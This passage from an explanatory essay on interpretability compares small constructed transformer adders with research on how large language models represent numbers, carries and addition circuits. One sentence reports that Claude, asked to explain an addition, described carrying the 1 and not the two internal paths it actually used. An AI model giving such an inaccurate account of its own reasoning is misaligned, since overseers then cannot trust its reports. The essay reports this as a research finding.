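Drori found a circuit even for a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The circuit was more than 95% accurate with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for ordinary pronouns. The search seems to have assembled a new computation from parts that normally do something else.

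As Drori says, these results are evidence against the pruning method rather than against sparse training. Drori set removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using averages might have made the circuits more faithful, but for pronouns it also made them much larger, with about 100 nodes.

Having several explanations that fit may not matter if they all make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people should decide whether they want an explanation for predicting a model, controlling it or understanding it. The pronoun circuits show that two explanations can agree on every example in one set and disagree completely on another, so testing predictions too narrowly is risky.

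### What fixed routing rules out

Constraining a model can reduce the number of possible explanations for how it works. When Wen and colleagues fixed a minimal first layer and used a particular embedding, the average difference between attention patterns fell from about 2.2 to 0.24. They suggest that the constraint pushes training towards similar solutions. However, other embeddings and learning rates still led to different patterns, most of them unlike the stack that people might expect.

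Fixed routing goes further because the reader no longer has to work out where each head attends. If a head always reads the current column, every valid explanation must include that fact. Training can't make the head read every column instead, and neither can pruning that leaves the pattern unchanged. Training can still change the values that the head moves and what the MLP does with them.

The hand-built adder with four ReLU units shows how much ambiguity can remain in a small model. One pair of units computes the carry and adds it to the digit sum. The other pair determines whether to subtract ten, and computes the effect of the carry separately from the same inputs. With the first pair disabled, the model would no longer add 1 but would still subtract ten at the right times. One could reasonably say that the first pair computes the carry or that both pairs do, and both descriptions fit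 the same routing and answers.

This ambiguity doesn't affect the 722-case proof of correctness, because the proof works without deciding which units represent the carry. Fixed routing is therefore more useful for proving that an adder works than for finding the only correct description of how it works.

### Parameters, connections and roles

The hope that smaller models are easier to interpret runs together three quantities. The number of parameters is how many separate values someone has to specify. The number of active connections is how many non-zero links carry information when the model runs. The number of roles per parameter is how many different uses each value has. A change that reduces one can leave another unchanged or increase it:

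| Change to the model | Parameters | Active connections | Roles per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a weight to zero | Fewer, if zeros don't count | Fewer | Unchanged for the other weights |
| Tie two matrices | Fewer | Unchanged | More |
| Generate an embedding table from a formula | Fewer | Usually unchanged | More |
| Replace learned attention with a fixed pattern | Usually fewer | Fewer, because queries and keys disappear | Unchanged for the other weights |
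| Widen a sparse model, keeping the number of non-zero weights | More by a dense count | Unchanged | Probably fewer |

Fixed attention patterns and zeros are the safest reductions for interpretability, since they remove parts of the computation. Tying is riskier because it saves parameters by using the same ones in several roles. A formula also gives each parameter several roles, but they follow a regular pattern that may be easy to understand. For example, the step between neighbouring digits on Zarechnev's arc affects nine of the ten digits, but its effect can be explained in one sentence.

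AdderBoard rewards a low parameter count, so contestants have a strong incentive to tie matrices and none to keep roles separate. A ranking for interpretability would also have to count connections and roles. Connections are easy to count, but roles are harder because analysts can disagree about whether a weight that responds to one-digit and two-digit numbers has one role or two.

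## How large language models add, compared with small circuits

Small circuits would be more useful if they helped predict what happens inside large models. Addition is a good test because researchers have also examined how language models such as Llama, Qwen and Claude do it. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that there is still no unified account, but the partial accounts are detailed enough to compare with the constructed adders.

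| Part of the task | Constructed adders | Language models studied so far | Does it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing the digits together | Heads with attention patterns fixed in advance | A few heads that fetch the numbers | The heads' job does, but fixed routing doesn't |
| Carry | A threshold with a wide margin | A noisy estimate, or no separate carry | Partly |
| Representing numbers | One line, arc or circle of digits | Several circles and a line | Yes, in a richer form |
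| Choosing the answer | One or two thresholds and a digit table | Many neurons that each favour some answers | Mostly not |

### One token or several

The way a model splits numbers into tokens changes the task. Constructed adders read and write one digit at a time. Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number up to 999, so for 457 + 368 it reads two number tokens and writes the answer, 825, in one step. It doesn't have to align digits in separate positions or pass a carry from one step to the next. Qwen3 writes its answer digit by digit, like the constructed adders, but starts with the highest digit.

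Llama 3 also seems to keep track of columns when it adds. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a model's internal vectors. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probes could read both column sums and carry signals from the middle layers, while information about the whole result appeared in deeper layers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

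### Bringing the numbers together

Very few attention heads seem to matter for addition. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) reports the effect of disabling each of Llama-7B's 1,024 heads in turn. Accuracy on two-digit arithmetic fell by no more than about 2 percentage points for 976 heads, and by 10 points or more for only three. Disabling the most important head cut accuracy on addition from 96.8% to 42.9%.

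Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found that the model needs attention only up to layer 17 to add three-digit numbers. Yan copied internal vectors from one sum into another and checked whether the model then gave the first sum's answer. Up to layer 16, copying the vectors at every position except the last transferred the answer about 99% of the time, and copying only the last one never did. From layer 17 onwards, the results were reversed. Switching off attention in layers 18 to 32 left accuracy at 99.9% or higher, but switching it off in layer 17 as well reduced accuracy to almost zero. The last 15 layers therefore work only on the vector at the last position, using only their MLPs.

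Constructed adders divide the work in a similar way, but their heads can use the known position of every digit. In ordinary text, the two numbers can be anywhere, so a language model has to find them by content. Li and colleagues fixed the attention patterns of a quarter of a language model's heads with little loss in performance, but they chose heads whose attention hardly varied between texts, which probably excludes the ones that retrieve numbers.

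Small trained models can learn column alignment on their own. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) reports a staircase attention pattern in the first layer of a four-digit adder, where each digit attends to the matching digit in the other number. Alignment is harder to learn for long numbers. *Position Coupling* (2024) supplies it by giving all the digits in a column the same position number, much as MicroAdder does. Models trained this way on sums of up to 30 digits got over 95% right at 200 digits. Alignment therefore seems to account for much of the difficulty of long addition, but the method works only if someone labels the columns first.

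### Carries without a wide margin

In 2025, researchers found that a few attention heads in the middle layers of the language model Mistral-7B control carries of different lengths. By intervening on the model, they raised its accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2% to 38%. This improvement is better evidence for the heads' role than a drop in accuracy would be, because many more changes would break the model's addition than repair it. But the model still got most of the sums wrong, so the intervention didn't fix every source of error in long addition.

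The closest match in a small model is what *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* calls a decision head. When that head was removed, the four-digit adder's answers were either right or off by one, as expected if the head determined whether to carry.

Off-by-one errors are also common in large models. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied them in Qwen3-4B, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a quantity they call the carry potential:

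Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the correct carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1.

If the model's estimate of Φ is slightly noisy, the model will sometimes get the carry wrong when Φ is close to a whole number. The errors in Qwen3-4B follow this pattern. Wen and colleagues plotted the model's final vectors in two dimensions and found ten clusters, one for each digit it could write. Each cluster divides into three strands, for incoming carries of 0, 1 and 2, and most of the wrong answers lie in the sparse areas between clusters or strands.

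For random numbers, the fractional part of Φ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would cause a wrong carry at about 0.8% of positions. Long runs of nines would cause far more errors. For the first digit of 4999999999 + 5000000000, Φ is 0.999999999, and adding 1 to the second number makes Φ exactly 1. Even a tiny amount of noise would make the choice between these two values random.

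The column-by-column adder built earlier avoids this weakness by writing the lowest digit first, so its carry test has the same wide margin however long the numbers are. Litzenberger's adder is more like Qwen3-4B. It writes the highest digit first and depends on one graded quantity that combines all the columns, so it needs 64-bit arithmetic.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) gives a simpler account, in which every language model it examined estimates the carry by looking only one digit ahead. With two addends, this leaves the carry uncertain whenever the next column adds up to nine. The two accounts may be compatible, because each column contributes only about a tenth as much to Φ as the one to its left, so noise of around 0.1 would hide most of the contribution from columns beyond the first.

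The one-layer adder that Quirke and Barez studied has a similar limit, of two columns instead of one, but more layers can overcome it. The larger adders that Quirke and colleagues trained compute each column's own carry early and work out long carry chains only just before writing the answer.

The evidence for the carry potential is incomplete. Wen and colleagues generally assume that the model adds each column correctly, an assumption they check separately, and treat an off-by-one answer as a carry error. They also used probes to read the column sum and Φ from the model's vectors, and corrected many wrong digits by checking that the two agreed. The vectors often contained the right information even when the model wrote the wrong digit, but the model itself might not combine the two quantities this way.

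### Numbers on several circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three language models that read each number as a single token. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. They found that these models represent a number a with a straight line and four circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

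They call this combination of nine quantities a generalised helix. To test whether GPT-J uses it, they ran the model on a sum, replaced its internal vector for the first number with a helix version of a different number, and measured how much this raised the score of the new correct answer. At the best layer, the score rose by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they used the real vector for the different number. Nine directions chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible gave 6.1, and a polynomial with nine terms gave 3.1.

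A model that represents numbers as points on circles can add them by adding their angles. For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 puts 36 at 216° and 59 at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, the same direction as 180°, which is where numbers ending in 5 are. The table shows how some possible answers would rank if the model simply added up, across the four circles, the cosines of the angles between each answer and the right one.

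| Possible answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The short periods rule out the nearest numbers, and the long period rules out other numbers that end in 5. The periods alone cannot distinguish 195 from 95, so the model would need the straight line to separate them. Adding 9 to 6 moves the period-100 angle past the next multiple of ten, so there is no separate carry.

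Ganesan's five-parameter adder also uses the circle with period 10. An AI agent designing a tiny adder and language models trained on ordinary text both ended up with this circle, probably because decimal notation makes a period of ten useful to any adder.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm. The name and the idea come from earlier work on one-layer transformers trained to add and take remainders, so researchers had learned from a small trained model what to look for in much larger ones.

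But neither they nor the researchers who first described the algorithm in small models could isolate the step that combines the two angles. The helix also did less well on some other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, it raised the correct answer's score by 5.2, compared with 6.7 for the nine general-purpose directions. Even one-layer transformers sometimes use a different method, called the Pizza algorithm, so finding circles in a model doesn't show which algorithm it uses.

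### Many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied some of the same models and reached a different conclusion. They found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough for Llama3-8B to do arithmetic. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180, and many then raise the scores of answers that fit. An automatic method matched 91% of the neurons to such a pattern. Nikankin and colleagues call the combination a "bag of heuristics".

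They tested this by disabling all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on sums that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on sums that didn't fit. Many rules contribute to each answer, so removing one usually doesn't make the answer wrong. The rules also developed gradually during Pythia-6.9B's training, whereas Zarechnev saw whole-sum accuracy jump suddenly in small adders.

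The two accounts partly describe the same neurons in different terms. If a neuron's input rises and falls with a period of 10 as the sum increases, and the neuron fires only near the peak, it will look like a rule for sums ending in a particular digit. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves, roughly 75% of the performance remained. The disagreement is about whether these neurons carry out one organised method or a collection of separate rules.

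In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, adds 36 and 59. They approximated its MLPs with a large set of more interpretable features and followed the connections between them. One path estimates the sum at about 92. Another computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When asked to explain its answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1 rather than these two paths.

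When the researchers suppressed the circuit's features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which keeps the tens digit but changes the last one. This fits the account of two separate paths. Adding 9 + 9 in the last column would explain the final 8, but suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so that explanation doesn't hold in general.

Claude's features for specific pairs of digits have no counterpart in the constructed adders. They are useful because a single ReLU unit can't detect that a sum is exactly 5. If the unit is on for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums use the same first digits (1 and 2) and the same second digits (3 and 4). In the constructed adders, units only have to detect conditions such as "at least ten", and the digit table selects the exact digit.

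All of these models end with a dot product with an output table, but the directions that represent digits can be less stable in a large model. In Llama-3-8B, Yan found a direction that changes the tens digit of the answer, but it mostly stopped working when the hundreds digit was different. Rotating the direction by a learned amount largely restored the effect. In a constructed adder with one digit per token, the direction for 7 is the same in every column. Llama's output tokens for numbers represent whole numbers, so none of them means "7 in the tens column".

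Tracing also leaves out much of what a constructed adder makes explicit. Its graphs omit the computations that determine which tokens the model attends to, according to a later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. The post adds a way to trace these computations, but many questions about attention remain open.

### A circuit that follows rules in the prompt

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) studied a task that depends almost entirely on routing in *Circuit explained*. A prompt might give the colours A = red, B = blue and D = pink, and one example of an operation S, B S D = pink blue pink. The model must then work out A S B, which is blue red blue because S outputs the second argument's colour, then the first's, then the second's again.

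Their transformer has a two-layer encoder that reads the prompt and a two-layer decoder that writes the answer, with eight heads of each kind per layer. It got 94% of 2,000 new problems right. They describe its method in three steps:

1. Unbind: replace each colour in the example with the position of its symbol. In B S D, B is first and D is third, so pink blue pink becomes 3, 1, 3.
2. Rebind: attach those positions to the new symbols. In A S B, red gets position 1 and blue gets position 3.
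3. Produce: read off the colours in the order 3, 1, 3, which gives blue red blue.

To test this, they swapped the position information for the two new symbols. The main output head then attended to the wrong colour, as predicted. Accuracy fell only to 76%, because other heads have a similar function. Random shuffles didn't produce the same systematic shift.

The model doesn't seem to have a vector that represents "second, first, second". Linear probes trained to identify the operation did no better than chance. The example in the prompt contains the pattern, spread over several tokens, and the heads copy from it one item at a time. Other researchers have found vectors in larger models that represent whole functions. This circuit therefore shows one way of applying a rule, and large models may use both methods.

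The adders' routing can be fixed because the rule is in their weights, whereas the routing in Tang and colleagues' model has to change with the rule in the prompt. But both kinds of circuit depend heavily on the input format. The period-11 adder fails without leading zeros, and the accuracy of Tang and colleagues' model fell to chance when they moved the operation from the middle of the question to the front. They found the same key heads in a second small model with more layers and fewer heads, but left open whether large language models have a similar circuit.

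### How far small circuits generalise

On one view, small circuits can be useful without resembling large models. They can supply hypotheses, as the Clock algorithm did. They also supply vocabulary, and Tang and colleagues describe the attention heads they study in terms of QK and OV circuits, which Elhage and colleagues introduced for small attention-only transformers. Researchers can also test interpretability tools on small circuits whose workings they already know, which is the main use of compiled models. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* takes the method Anthropic used on Claude and tries it on a circuit in GPT-2 Small that researchers already understood.

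The opposing view is that a solution designed for one task and one input format is weak evidence about how a model trained on many works. Nikankin and colleagues say it is unclear whether findings from specialised toy models extend to general-purpose ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma-2-9B, which reads each digit separately, must need extra steps to combine them. Claude's feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations, where the model, unlike a constructed adder, must first infer that addition is needed.

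So far, the ideas that have transferred best to large models come from small trained models. They include the Clock algorithm, heads that control carries and the failure to look far enough ahead. Constructed adders have been more useful for explaining why a method is difficult. For example, writing the highest digit first turns an easy carry into one that needs high precision. This favours a limited version of the first view, in which small circuits help researchers choose what to test in a large model but not predict its whole method.

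Better evidence would come from predictions made before anyone examines a model. For example, someone could test a new digit-by-digit model on sums in which a carry crosses one, two, three or more columns that add up to nine. If the model estimates Φ with constant noise, its error rate should approach 50% as the number of these columns grows. If it recovers carries as the column-by-column adder does, the number of columns shouldn't matter. If it relies on many separate rules, errors should depend more on the particular numbers being added. If such predictions were repeatedly correct, they would support the view that findings from small circuits transfer to large models.

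Researchers could test the opposing view by writing the same sums with commas, in words or with leading zeros, and checking whether the same heads and neurons still compute the answer. If the model used different heads and neurons for each format, an explanation based on one format would help little with the others. The claim about testing tools needs separate evidence, because a method that recovers known small circuits could still give wrong predictions about large models. Comparing how the same tools rank on small circuits and on large models would show whether the small tests are worth running.
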